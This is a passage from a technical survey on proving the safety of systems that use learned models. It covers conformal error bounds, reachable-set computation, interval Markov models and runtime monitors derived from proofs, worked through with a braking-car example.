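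A sampled bound can also be combined with a proof about the network. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning* (2022) trains a network to predict the safety score that a driving simulator gives to a scenario. It uses samples to calculate a number λ* that bounds the difference between the network and the simulator, and it continues training until λ* is small enough. A network verifier can then check whether the predicted score minus λ* stays above a safety threshold in every scenario. The combined result still allows exceptions because λ* covers nearly all scenarios rather than all of them.

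### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking estimates a property of a system by running random simulations until the estimate is accurate enough. It usually needs many runs, and a surrogate can reduce the computation each run takes. *Formal Certification of Surrogate Models for Cyber-Physical Systems Verification* (Esposito and Picchiami, 2022) tested this on a simulated pump that keeps the water in a tank at about 2.2 m. They wanted to estimate the average relative deviation from the desired level to within 2% of its value, with 98% confidence.

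| Step | Without a surrogate | With a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations for training | None | 1,000 |
| Simulations for certifying the surrogate | None | 4,471 |
| Runs for the final estimate | 60,610 simulations | 82,163 surrogate predictions |
| Total time | About 6 hours | About 32 minutes |
| Estimated average deviation | 0.147 | 0.148 |

The algorithm sets the number of samples during the run. It certified that the surrogate's mean relative error was about 1.1%. The final estimate cannot be more accurate than this, so the method reports failure if the user requests greater accuracy.

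A small mean error is not enough for a safety proof, as the tests of the Koopman network showed, and it isn't always enough for estimating an average. Suppose the true value is 0.1 in 99% of scenarios and 10 in the rest, and the surrogate is exact in the first group but returns zero in the second. Its mean relative error is 1%, but its average is about half the true one. Esposito and Picchiami's argument therefore requires the further assumption that large relative errors do not concentrate where the true values are large. In the pump experiment, the two estimates agreed closely.

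### An aircraft surrogate that should overestimate

Airbus researchers have used a statistical bound for a problem much like the braking car's. A cockpit alerting system has to predict whether an aircraft can stop before the end of the runway. The physics model for this needs too much memory and computing time to run on board, so Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta (2020) replaced it with a small network in *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*. Because only an underestimated stopping distance is dangerous, they call the network safe if it overestimates the physics model's distance with high probability.

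The method adds the same distance to every prediction, using the smallest shift that removes all underestimates on a held-out calibration set. Because the shift is chosen after seeing the data, an ordinary bound for one fixed surrogate would not apply. The method therefore uses a bound proved for all possible shifts at once.

*Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) reports results for 544,000 training cases and 181,000 calibration cases. Before the shift, the networks underestimated the distance in more than half of the test cases. Afterwards, the rate of underestimates was guaranteed to be at most 4 in 10,000, with a one in a billion chance that the calibration set was misleading. There was at most one underestimate among 181,000 further test cases. The rank-based argument would tighten the guarantee to about 1.1 in 10,000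 with the same calibration set.

The shift made the predictions much less accurate, because the worst calibration case determines how far every prediction moves. The mean squared error rose from about 5 to 142 with one standard training loss and to 112 with another. A new loss that accounts for the expected shift during training lowered the mean squared error to 94, so the typical error was still about four times as large as before the shift.

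Ducoffe points out that the guarantee depends on how the researchers sample the inputs. If they sample uniformly from a region, adding an equally large region where the network always overestimates would halve the failure rate without making any landing safer. This is a practical problem because certification authorities require the region to cover more than the conditions an aircraft will meet.

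Since the reference is a program, engineers can also aim for a guarantee that covers every input. In *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021) do this by assuming that the physics model is monotonic, for example that a faster aircraft never needs less distance. The distance at one speed is then an upper limit for all lower speeds. They train a monotonic network to stay above a chosen set of these limits. According to Ducoffe, the network's root mean square error on an industrial dataset was 446, compared with 3.3 for a network without a guarantee.

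### Conformal bounds for learned controllers

Airbus can query its physics model for a reference output at any input. Ma and colleagues study reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error from a reward, without needing the system's equations. Their method, ReCORS, trains one network to control the system and another to predict its next state. From a given starting state, it applies the prediction network repeatedly and puts a conformal envelope around each predicted state. The starting state passes if no envelope overlaps the unsafe states. Training also favours narrow envelopes that stay clear of unsafe states, which encourages the controller to avoid situations the model predicts badly.

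Ma and colleagues tested ReCORS on seven simulated tasks, including lane keeping and drone flight. They calculated the envelopes from 1,000 recorded paths, with α = 0.1 for a whole path, and then checked N = 2,000 new starting states. Their lower limit on the probability of a safe path is

(share that passed − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)))·(1−α)·(1−δ),

where the square root allows for luck in the choice of the 2,000 starting states and δ = 0.05 is the probability that this allowance is too small. Even if all 2,000 pass, the formula gives only 83%. In one task, the controller balances a pole on a moving cart. ReCORS guaranteed safety with high probability for at least 50 steps, which is 2.5 seconds, whereas none of the five comparison methods gave a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. Over much longer runs, the ReCORS controllers violated the safety limits very rarely.

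The 83% therefore mainly reflects the chosen settings. Setting α and δ to 0.01 would raise the highest possible result to about 94%, but would also widen the envelopes, so fewer starting states would pass. For brakes, even 94% would be far too low. A high verified figure can also be misleading, because two comparison methods scored well on some drone tasks just by learning to hover in place.

The hybrid controller described earlier, *Neural Barriers*, uses conformal prediction to set D, the limit on the learned residual's error, and recalculates it ten times per second during flight. This is difficult because no sensor measures the residual directly. *Neural Barriers* offers two workarounds.

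The simpler way to estimate the residual is to divide the change between two successive state measurements by the time between them, then subtract what the known equations predict. This amplifies noise. If two speed readings 0.01 s apart are each accurate to 0.01 m/s, the estimated braking can be wrong by 2 m/s². In the flight tests, the researchers therefore smoothed both the estimated and the predicted residual, so the bound covered the difference between the smoothed signals.

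The other way applies conformal prediction to the state, which sensors can measure, and converts the result into a bound on the residual. If the predicted state is within q of the real one with high enough probability, then

D = ½(L_t·l_t + L_h·l_h) + (L_h + 2)·q.

L_t and L_h are Lipschitz constants of the real and the learned residual, while l_t and l_h limit how fast the real and the predicted state change. Engineers can control L_h through the network's weights, but they have to assume a value for L_t, so this version of the statistical bound brings back a smoothness assumption. Suppose both residuals of the braking car can change by 0.1 m/s² per m/s, and both speeds fall by 5.8 m/s each second. The first term alone is then 0.58 m/s², even if the model predicts every speed perfectly. With q = 0.1 m/s, D is 0.79 m/s², just below the ±0.8 at which the proof fails.

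In simulation, this version kept the robot much further from obstacles than necessary, so the flight tests used the estimated residuals. A 38 g drone flew a figure eight around two obstacles in a 7.6 m/s wind, with α = 0.1. The table gives averages over five flights. The worst-case controller has no learned residual, and the adaptive controller uses a residual model with a fixed simple form.

| Controller | Share of time inside the safety margin | Average distance from the margin |
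|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Adaptive, simple residual | 53% | 0.06 m |
| *Neural Barriers*, trained in flight | 0.38% to 1.43% | 0.16 to 0.18 m |
| *Neural Barriers*, trained beforehand | 0.41% to 1.38% | 0.12 to 0.14 m |

The learned residual let the drone fly closer to the obstacles than the worst-case controller did, with somewhat more violations. Those violations are compatible with a 90% guarantee, which is weak because it applies to each control step separately. A 150-second flight contains 15,000 steps, so a 10% failure rate allows 1,500 of them to fail. The controller also bases each bound on at most 120 recent measurements. Even if it weighted them equally, they could support a guarantee of at most 99.2% per step.

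### Coverage is an average over cases

A conformal guarantee of 99% covers 99% of stops on average, but the failures may all occur under the same conditions. Suppose 1% of stops happen with overheated brakes that deliver only 4.5 m/s² where the network predicts 5.8, while the error in all other stops is at most 0.5 m/s². There is a 37% chance that 99 held-out stops include no overheated brakes. The envelope is then at most ±0.5 m/s² and the proof succeeds, but the car needs 44.4 m to stop whenever its brakes are overheated. If the held-out stops include an overheated case, the envelope grows to ±1.3 m/s² and the proof fails for cold brakes as well.

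Engineers can calculate a separate envelope for each group of conditions, such as hot and cold brakes. The conformal guarantee then holds within each group, but each group needs its own 99 stops. On a test track, engineers can heat the brakes deliberately, so they don't have to wait for rare cases. But ten ranges each of speed, disc temperature and tyre wear make 1,000 groups, which need 99,000 stops. Engineers also have to know in advance which conditions matter. If the failures depend on water in the brake fluid, grouping by temperature will not isolate them.

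Using smaller groups cannot turn this into a guarantee for every individual state, because most exact combinations of speed, temperature and wear never occur in the held-out data. The error there could have any value unless engineers assume it varies smoothly between states.

The proof of the ReCORS formula assumes that the conformal bound holds with probability 1−α from every fixed starting state, but split conformal prediction only guarantees this on average over starting states. The paths that leave their envelopes could therefore come mostly from starting states that passed the check. To allow for this, we can subtract α from the share of starting states that passed instead of multiplying that share by 1−α. This lowers the result from 82.9% to 82.6% if all 2,000 starting states pass, and from about 40% to 35% if half of them do.

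### A new controller changes the cases

Exchangeability can also fail because of the guarantee itself. Suppose human drivers recorded the held-out stops and usually braked early and gently. Once engineers have proved that the car can stop within 40 m, its controller may brake later and harder, which heats the discs. Stops with hot discs become more common than in the held-out data, so the next error is more likely to rank near the top. (The problem is worse if the controller searches for commands that look good only because the model is wrong.)

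The most direct remedy is to collect new held-out stops with the new controller. ReCORS follows this principle by predicting whole paths under a fixed controller. If the starting states always come from the same distribution, the recorded and future paths are exchangeable, even though the states within one path are not. Each change to the controller requires a new set of paths, and someone has to run the controller before it has a guarantee. This works in a simulator or on an empty test track, but not for *Neural Barriers*, where each new bound changes the drone's commands and therefore the states it visits next.

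If the mix of conditions changes but braking under each condition stays the same, which statisticians call a covariate shift, engineers can reuse the old data with different weights. For example, if hot brakes made up 1% of the held-out stops but will make up 10% of future ones, each hot stop should count ten times as much as before. *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) adapts a related family of methods to such shifts, because the standard versions assume that held-out and future data have the same distribution. The engineers must know how much more common each condition will become, and the held-out data must contain enough examples of it. The weights don't help if the manufacturer changes the brake pads, because that changes braking under the same conditions.

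A more general approach assumes a limit τ on how much the probability of any event can change. If engineers calculate the envelope for a failure probability of α − τ, the true failure probability is still at most α after the shift. For α = 0.01 and τ = 0.005, this roughly doubles the required number of stops, to 199. If τ is 0.01 or more, no finite number is enough. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) study this problem for reachable sets in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*. They train a surrogate on sampled paths, calculate its reachable set and enlarge the set by a statistical error term. But engineers cannot determine τ from held-out data collected before the shift.

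*Neural Barriers* gives recent measurements more weight, using a method published by Barber and colleagues in 2023. The newest measurement has weight ρ, the one before it ρ², and so on. This helps when conditions change slowly, since recent measurements are the most relevant. The weighting also limits how much data can count. With ρ = 0.99, all past measurements together count as at most 99, so α can never be below 0.01, however long the drone flies.

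The paper states the full 1−α guarantee for this weighted version, but that guarantee cannot hold for arbitrary changes. For example, if a strong wind starts suddenly, every measurement in the memory still comes from calm air. In the simulations, with a target of 60%, the bounds based on estimated residuals contained the true residual between 57% and 82% of the time. Coverage was lower at the start of each run and reached the target after about ten seconds of data.

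Adaptive conformal prediction requires no assumption about how the data change. It widens the envelope after every error that falls outside it and narrows it slightly after every error that falls inside. If errors keep falling outside, the envelope eventually becomes unlimited, so over a long enough period the share of failures approaches α for any sequence of data. However, the software has to observe each error before it can respond. The guarantee also covers only the long-run share, so with α = 0.01 the car could fail in every emergency stop if these made up less than 1% of all its stops.

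## Carrying the error bound through to a safety proof

An error envelope limits how wrong a model can be at one moment, but a safety proof has to cover everything that happens until the car stops. A short formula was enough for the braking car because its speed falls by at least 5.3 m/s every second. Most systems are more complicated, so software moves forward in small time steps and calculates every state the system could be in after each step.

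### From one step to a whole run

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write a single step as

next(x) = { x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + d)·Δt : d in E }.

F(x) is the rate at which the state x changes by itself, u(x) is the controller's command, and the matrix B converts the command into a rate of change. E is the set of possible disturbances, and Δt is the step length. For a hybrid model, engineers can let F be the sum of the core and the network and E be the error envelope.

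The software starts with the set of all possible initial states. It applies the step to every state in this set with every disturbance in the envelope, then uses the resulting set as the input to the next step. Akinwande and colleagues call a system safe if no set contains an unsafe state and the system is certain to reach a goal, such as standing still, from every initial state.

The table shows the reachable sets for the braking car. Braking lies between 5.3 and 6.3 m/s² with the network's correction, and between 4 and 8 m/s² with the core alone.

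| Time | Speed, corrected model | Position, corrected model | Speed, core alone | Position, core alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 13.7 to 14.7 m/s | 16.9 to 17.4 m | 12 to 16 m/s | 16 to 18 m |
| 2 s | 7.4 to 9.4 m/s | 27.4 to 29.4 m | 4 to 12 m/s | 24 to 32 m |
| 3 s | 1.1 to 4.1 m/s | 31.7 to 36.2 m | 0 to 8 m/s | 25 to 42 m |
| 4 s | 0 m/s | 31.7 to 37.7 m | 0 to 4 m/s | 25 to 48 m |

With the corrected model, the car has certainly stopped after four seconds, and no set contains a position beyond 40 m. With the core alone, the set after three seconds contains positions beyond 40 m, so the proof fails, even though a real car might never get that far.

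### How fast the error grows

The uncertainty about the car's position grows from 0.5 m after one second to 4.5 m after three. In other systems it can grow much faster, because an error in the state causes further errors in the rate of change. Grönwall's inequality, also used to certify the physics-informed networks, bounds this growth. The table shows the bound for a model with an error of up to ε = 0.1 per second in its rate of change and no error at the start.

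| Time | Errors grow at a rate of 1 per second | Errors neither grow nor shrink | Errors shrink at a rate of 1 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2 s | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 5 s | 14.7 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 10 s | 2,200 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

When errors grow exponentially, a more accurate network helps little. Suppose the proof can tolerate an error of 1. With ε = 0.1, the bound reaches this limit after 2.4 seconds. Each tenfold improvement in accuracy adds only a little over two seconds, so the bound reaches the limit after 4.6 seconds with ε = 0.01 and 6.9 seconds with ε = 0.001.

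Feedback helps much more. Suppose a system follows dx/dt = x + u + d, so that without control any deviation from zero grows at a rate of 1 per second. If the controller measures x and commands u = −2x, the equation becomes dx/dt = −x + d. Deviations now shrink at the same rate, and starting from zero, x never exceeds 0.1 however long the system runs. But if the measurement of x can be wrong by 0.05, the command can be wrong by 0.1, and the limit on x doubles to 0.2.

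Engineers can also restart the forecast often from new measurements, as in the inverted-pendulum test. With ε = 0.1 and a growth rate of 1, a half-second forecast is wrong by at most 0.065, plus any error carried over from the measurement. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a related result about controllers that search a learned model for the plan with the highest predicted value. Such a controller may choose a plan that looks better in the model but is worse in reality. The paper derives a "safe horizon", the longest planning horizon at which this effect provably stays below a chosen tolerance. The horizon is unlimited for a perfect model and falls to little more than one step for a maximally inaccurate one.

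The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a short forecast does not prove safety by itself, because the harm may occur after the forecast ends. A car travelling at 20 m/s with an obstacle 25 m ahead passes a one-second check, since it covers at most 20 m in that second. But it needs up to 37.7 m to stop, so a crash may already be unavoidable.

The forecast therefore has to continue until the car reaches a state where it can remain safe, such as standing still. Each time the controller replans, it can check a plan that ends with the car stopped, carry out the first part, and measure again. If the next plan fails the check, the controller carries out the rest of the previous plan, which has already passed. The forecast must still cover almost four seconds, but new measurements stop errors from accumulating over a whole journey.

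### When the sets grow faster than the errors

The calculated set can also grow even when the errors do not. Take the controlled system dx/dt = −x with no disturbance. In one step of 0.1 seconds, x becomes x − 0.1x. If x starts between −1 and 1, the new value lies between −0.9 and 0.9.

Simple interval arithmetic gives a wider range, from −1.1 to 1.1, because it calculates the ranges of x and 0.1x separately and then allows every combination of the two, including impossible ones such as x = 1 with 0.1x = −0.1. After 50 steps, the calculated range is ±117, while the true range is ±0.005. The controller still works, but the calculation doesn't capture its stabilizing effect.

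Enclosing the reachable states in a simple shape causes a similar problem. Suppose a system with two variables rotates every state 45 degrees around the origin at each step. After one step, an upright square of starting states stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it is about 1.4 times as wide as the original square. If the software keeps only the box, each further step enlarges it by the same factor. After eight steps, every state is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide as the original square.

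The remedy in both cases is to record how the current state depends on the starting state. A program that keeps the formula 0.9x instead of two separate ranges gets the right answer. Engineers can also split the starting set into smaller parts, much as in the box-by-box certification, follow each separately and combine the results.

Engineers can find out which kind of growth they have by simulating many individual runs. The true reachable set is at least as large as the spread of these runs and no larger than the calculated set. If the spread is close to the calculated set, the growth is real, and only a narrower envelope or a better controller will reduce it. If the calculated set is much larger, either the arithmetic overestimates the reachable set or the simulations missed the extreme cases.

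### DiffReach

DiffReach, a program that Shen and Chou (2026) present in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, tackles loose arithmetic in systems that combine known equations with networks. It describes each reachable set by a Taylor model, in its simplest form

state = c + A·z + I.

Here c is the centre of the set, and z describes where in the initial set the system started and how much time has passed. The matrix A describes how each variable depends on z, and the interval I covers the error in this linear formula. For n variables, A has about n² entries. Full quadratic terms would be more precise but would need about n³ coefficients.

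For known equations, DiffReach first calculates an approximate formula for the solution over a short time interval and guesses how large the formula's error could be. It then inserts the formula and the guessed error into the equation and integrates. If the result stays within the guessed error of the formula, the true solution provably does too, throughout the interval. If not, the program increases the guessed error and tries again.

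For networks, DiffReach uses CROWN, which calculates linear upper and lower bounds like those of ∂-CROWN. It forces both bounds to have the same slope, so the result is again a linear formula plus an interval. Earlier programs that combined the two methods typically converted the sets to boxes in between, which discarded the dependence on the starting state. One box-based program, immrax, returned infinitely large sets in up to 95% of cases when Shen and Chou tested it on the equations of a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone).

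They also tested DiffReach on larger systems and compared each result with 100,000 simulated runs.

| System | State variables | Period covered | Width compared with the simulated runs | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six coupled quadrotors | 72 | 2 s | 1.37 times, averaged over positions | 0.20 s |
| Robot arm with ten joints | 40 | 1 s | 1.75 and 1.96 times, for the two coordinates of the arm's tip | 0.05 s |
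| The same arm, starting set split into 512 parts | 40 | 1 s | 1.53 and 1.44 times | 0.39 s |

These are good results for so many variables. Most of the calculated spread for the quadrotors is evidently real. Splitting removed some of the excess spread for the arm, so at least that part came from loose arithmetic.

Longer runs remain difficult. For a single quadrotor controlled by a network, the median volume of the calculated set was 1.9 times that of the simulated set over the standard period and 18.6 times over a period five times as long. The median excludes the 42% of cases in which the calculated volume became infinite. Splitting the quadrotor's starting angles into eight parts reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite volumes to 24%.

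Shen and Chou also use the program during training, by adding a penalty for large reachable sets to the loss. The resulting networks were slightly less accurate than ordinary ones, but their calculated reachable sets were much smaller. In a hardware demonstration, a robot arm pushed a T-shaped block around a forbidden area, using the reachable sets to replan about ten times per second. The dynamics networks in the planning experiments had far fewer variables than the six quadrotors. The block's network had five, and the quadrotor's had only the three coordinates of its position.

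The certificate covers uncertainty about the starting state, but Shen and Chou note that their guarantees hold "with respect to the learned dynamics". DiffReach's approach amounts to setting d to zero in the basic hybrid equation. Suppose the braking car's initial speed is known to within 0.1 m/s and the network predicts a deceleration of 5.8 m/s². The certified maximum stopping distance would be 34.8 m, but if the real deceleration is 5.3 m/s², the car could need up to 38.1 m.

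Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues had already described this gap in *Verisig* (2018). They verified networks that control systems with known equations. They considered replacing the equations with a network too, but objected that it was unclear how its properties would relate to those of the actual system. The gap remains in *A Data-Driven Hybrid Automaton Framework to Modeling Complex Dynamical Systems* (2023), by Yang, Mo and Xiang. They divide the state space into cells and train a small network for each, so calculating reachable sets takes less computation. But they judge the networks by mean squared error, which does not bound the error in any particular state.

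Closing the gap would take little extra programming. The software already collects errors in the interval I, so at each step it could add the envelope's half-width times the step length. This would make the sets larger, and the result would be only as reliable as the envelope, which Shen and Chou suggest obtaining by conformal prediction.

### Probabilities as intervals

Reachable sets show what could happen but not how likely it is. If engineers need probabilities, they can use a Markov decision process, which has a finite number of states and gives the probability of moving from each state to every other one under each command. An interval Markov decision process gives a lower and an upper limit for each probability, such as 0.9 and 1. The interval can be made wide enough to cover the error of a learned model.

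*Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression* (Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues, 2022) applies this to systems whose equations are unknown. The method divides the operating domain into cells and treats each cell as one state. Everything outside the domain becomes a single unsafe state that the system can never leave. The method then fits Gaussian processes to measurements and calculates where the fitted model sends each cell and how large its error could be there. An earlier version, *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2020), covered only safety properties, while the 2022 paper also handles requirements such as reaching a target without first entering a forbidden area.

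For the braking car, suppose one cell contains speeds from 10 to 10.5 m/s and each step lasts half a second. With predicted braking of 5.8 m/s², the model maps this cell to speeds from 7.1 to 7.6 m/s. If the braking error is at most 0.5 m/s² with probability 0.99, allowing for that error widens the range to 6.85 to 7.85 m/s. A cell from 6.5 to 8 m/s contains the whole range, so the probability of reaching it is between 0.99 and 1, and the probability of reaching a cell from 8 to 9.5 m/s is between 0 and 0.01. But if the grid had a boundary at 7.5 m/s, some starting speeds would lead to one side and some to the other. The cells on both sides would then have the uninformative probability interval from 0 to 1.

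The software works backwards from the end of the run. For each cell, it finds the probabilities within the intervals that make success least likely, then uses the result to evaluate the step before. This gives every cell a lower limit on its probability of success. Repeating the calculation with the probabilities that make success most likely gives an upper limit. If the requirement is 95%, a cell passes when its lower limit is above 95% and fails when its upper limit is below 95%. All other cells remain undecided.

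Jackson and colleagues tested only systems with two variables. With 100 measurements of a linear system, they could classify some cells, and with 2,000 the result approached the one they obtained from the known equations. For a nonlinear system, they used 2,000 measurements and 16,384 cells, and the whole calculation took 91.2 hours on an eight-core computer. Nearly all of the time in such calculations goes into finding where the model sends each cell and how large its error is. In a smaller test with 1,601 cells, this step took 482 seconds, while the final worst-case calculation took 0.2 seconds.

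The undecided region grew with the length of the run. One reason is that the worst case allows the system to stay in a cell forever if the range of states it can reach from that cell overlaps the cell itself. Smaller cells reduce this problem but take more computing time. The nonlinear test had two variables and used 128 cells along each axis. With four variables, the same resolution would need 268 million cells, and the calculation would take about 170 years at the same speed.

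The error limits in this method depend on B, the limit on the function norm that was so hard to obtain for safe Bayesian optimisation. Jackson and colleagues propose to calculate B by dividing the largest absolute value of the unknown function by the square root of the smallest value of the kernel. This formula is wrong in general. A counterexample uses the kernel with a length scale of 5 m/s and subtracts a bump centred on 11 m/s from one centred on 10 m/s. Between these two speeds, the difference is never larger than about 0.02 and the kernel is never smaller than 0.98, so the formula gives a limit of about 0.02. The actual norm is √(1 + 1 − 2·0.98) = 0.2, which is ten times as large. The published proof fails because it shows only that every entry of a certain matrix is non-negative, while the theorem it relies on requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite. Engineers therefore still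 have to assume a value for B.

In the nonlinear test, the starting state determines the path, so a success probability of 95% is a degree of confidence in the fitted model rather than a measure of randomness in the path. If the model is wrong about a cell, every run through that cell can fail in the same way.

Jackson and colleagues suggest the same construction could work with other learned models, provided their probabilistic error bounds are sound. An ordinary conformal bound for a network doesn't meet this condition as it stands, because its failures may all occur in one cell.

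### Combining several learned parts

A realistic car would have several learned parts, each with its own envelope. Suppose a surrogate predicts the disc temperature to within 20 °C, and the braking network takes this prediction as an input. The envelope of ±0.5 m/s² holds when the network receives the true temperature. If the network's output changes by at most 0.005 m/s² per degree, a temperature error of 20 °C changes it by at most 0.1 m/s², so the combined envelope is ±0.6 m/s². The car then needs up to 38.5 m to stop. Engineers can find the figure of 0.005 by examining the network alone, so this step requires no further assumption about the real brakes.

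The true temperature must also lie in the braking network's operating domain. If the domain ends at 500 °C and the surrogate predicts 490 °C, the disc could be at 510 °C, where the ±0.5 error bound no longer applies.

The parts can also influence each other in a loop. Braking heats the disc, so the temperature surrogate may need the predicted braking as one of its inputs. Suppose an error of 1 m/s² in the braking adds at most 10 °C to the temperature error. The limits on the two errors are then

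braking error ≤ 0.5 + 0.005 · (temperature error), and

temperature error ≤ 20 + 10 · (braking error).

Substituting the second line into the first gives a braking error of at most 0.6/(1 − 0.05) = 0.63 m/s² and a stopping distance of 38.7 m. This works because each trip around the loop multiplies an error by only 0.05. If that factor were 1 or more, the two limits could not bound either error, however accurate each part was on its own.

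Any error in a camera system that measures the distance to the obstacle takes up part of the remaining margin. If the error is at most 1 m, the car has to be able to stop within a measured distance of 39 m, and the proof still succeeds, but it fails if the error can be 2 m.

When the envelopes hold only with some probability, engineers can add the failure probabilities. If each of three parts leaves its envelope in at most 1% of cases, the chance that any of them does is at most 3%, whether or not the failures are related. Independence would lower this bound only to 2.97%, so it makes almost no difference when every part has to work.

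Whether failures are independent makes a large difference when one component is a backup for another. Dalrymple and colleagues give the rule for two redundant components, such as object detectors that use different sensors. If each fails at a rate of at most 1/n and the failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². Two detectors that each miss 1% of obstacles would both miss only one in 10,000. But if both fail in thick fog, they may miss nearly the same 1%. Networks trained on the same images are likely to share some weaknesses, so engineers need evidence of independence before they multiply the failure rates.

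Failures can also accumulate over time. In Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, a failure probability of 0.001 per step leaves a 37% chance that 1,000 steps all go well. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which studies chains of reasoning steps in language models, states the condition for this kind of formula. Here, the failure probability must be at most 0.001 at each step, whatever happened in earlier steps. The steps don't have to be independent, but a probability of 0.001 averaged over all runs is not enough. If every run of 1,000 steps contains exactly one failure, at a random step, then each step fails in only one run out of 1,000, but no run is free of failures.

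A conformal bound for single steps holds only on average, so engineers have to add up its failure probabilities over the steps of a run or use a single envelope for the whole run, as ReCORS does.

Some bounds do not weaken with time. A proved bound holds at every step. The Gaussian-process bound covers the whole operating domain at once, so if it holds with 99% probability, that probability is the same for a million steps as for one, as long as the system doesn't change.

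### The size of system that proofs can handle

Akinwande and colleagues call scalability "the central obstacle" to proofs about a network that controls a nonlinear system. Verifiers can handle much larger networks when they check the network alone. The benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) include image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters. The competition's control benchmarks use much smaller networks. One set, on controller stability, uses networks with 275 parameters, and another, on safety certificates for control systems, uses networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

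The difference arises because a controller's command changes the state, which is the input for its next command. Over 100 steps, the verifier must analyse 100 copies of the controller, each receiving a set that depends on all the earlier ones. Akinwande and colleagues divide existing software into two families. One, which includes DiffReach, passes sets forward step by step, which is fast but makes the sets too large. The other turns the networks and the equations into a single optimisation problem, which preserves the connections between steps but takes too long for large networks.

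Their own program, CLIPPER, is designed to combine the advantages. It uses a graphics processor to calculate linear bounds across the whole run. If the bounds are too loose to decide the question, it splits the problem into cases, either by dividing the range of a state variable or by treating a neuron's active and inactive states separately, and calculates new bounds for each case. Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier programs.

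The largest results for learned dynamics and for known equations are hard to compare, because they answer different questions.

| Work | System | State variables | What the proof covers | Error against the real system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues | Nonlinear system learned from measurements | 2 | Every starting cell, with no time limit | Included, if B is correct |
| Mathiesen and colleagues | Network that imitates a spacecraft's known equations | 7, including control inputs | The network's error at a single moment | Not included |
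| Shen and Chou | Six coupled quadrotors | 72 | One set of starting states, for 2 s | Not included |

Jackson and colleagues' proof includes the error between the model and the real system, but only for two variables. The proof for 72 variables leaves this error out. A reachable-set program could accept an envelope for 72 variables without much more computation, but engineers would first have to take enough measurements to obtain it.

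Abrupt changes in the dynamics cause further difficulty. Shen and Chou say their program mainly suits smooth dynamics and has trouble with systems in which objects make and break contact. When a tyre starts to slide, a different equation applies. If the reachable set includes states on both sides of this change, the software has to follow both cases, and a run with many such changes can produce a very large number of them.

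Faster software also cannot shrink a reachable set that is large because the model allows a wide range of behavior. For example, a pedestrian who may walk in any direction at up to 3 m/s can reach any point within 11 m during the 3.8 seconds the car may need to stop.

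## Checking the error bound during operation

Engineers can check during operation whether the model's error stays within the bound, because sensors soon measure the quantities it predicted. A program that compares the predictions with these measurements is called a runtime monitor.

### Predict, observe, compare

For the braking car, the monitor could repeat the following cycle ten times per second:

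1. Let the hybrid model predict the braking, here 5.8 ± 0.5 m/s².
2. Calculate what the envelope allows. Over the next 0.1 s, the speed must fall by between 0.53 and 0.63 m/s.
3. Measure how much the speed actually falls.
4. If the result is outside the range, switch to a fallback, such as a simpler controller or an emergency manoeuvre.

If sensor noise makes each speed reading wrong by up to 0.01 m/s, the measured drop can be wrong by up to 0.02 m/s. To avoid false alarms, the monitor has to accept any measured drop between 0.51 and 0.65 m/s. But it may then accept brakes that deliver only 4.9 m/s², with which the car needs 40.8 m to stop. Comparing readings 0.5 s apart reduces the uncertainty about the braking from 0.2 to 0.04 m/s², but delays the alarm.

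If a monitor runs ten checks per second, each with a 99% statistical envelope, an error will fall outside the envelope about once every ten seconds on average, even if the bound is correct. The monitor therefore has to track how often such errors occur, or recalculate the bound from recent data, as *Neural Barriers* does.

### Deriving the monitor from the proof

Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex method derives a monitor from a model that engineers have proved safe. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) explains the method with a simplified car. The car's position p must stay positive. Its controller sets the velocity v directly and runs at least once every T seconds. The model permits any velocity for which p + T·v > 0, since the car then can't reach zero before the controller runs again.

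KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine programs with differential equations, can prove that this car stays safe. The proof works by induction. If p is positive before a round of control and motion, it stays positive throughout that round and is therefore positive at the start of the next. The result holds for any number of rounds, whereas many reachable-set calculations cover only a fixed period.

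ModelPlex then turns the model's controller into a formula about the values before and after the controller runs. With ⁺ marking the values afterwards and t standing for the controller's clock, the formula requires

p⁺ = p,  p + T·v⁺ > 0  and  t⁺ = 0.

The controller must leave the position unchanged, choose a permitted velocity and reset its clock. A monitor can check these three conditions without knowing how the controller works, so the controller may be a neural network.

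If the values satisfy the formula, the model's controller could have made the same step. The safety proof covers every step that controller can make, including this one. The car stays safe if it also moves as the model's equations allow, but the formula checks only the controller's command. ModelPlex can also produce a monitor for the environment, which checks whether the observed motion is possible in the model. For a hybrid model, this environment monitor tests the error envelope.

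Engineers can also check the commands before deployment. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses a network verifier to prove that a network's commands satisfy the ModelPlex formula in every state that the safety proof covers. The safety proof then applies to the network for trips of any length. The commands need no monitor during operation, but the proof still assumes that the environment behaves like the model.

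### A monitored car on a simulated highway

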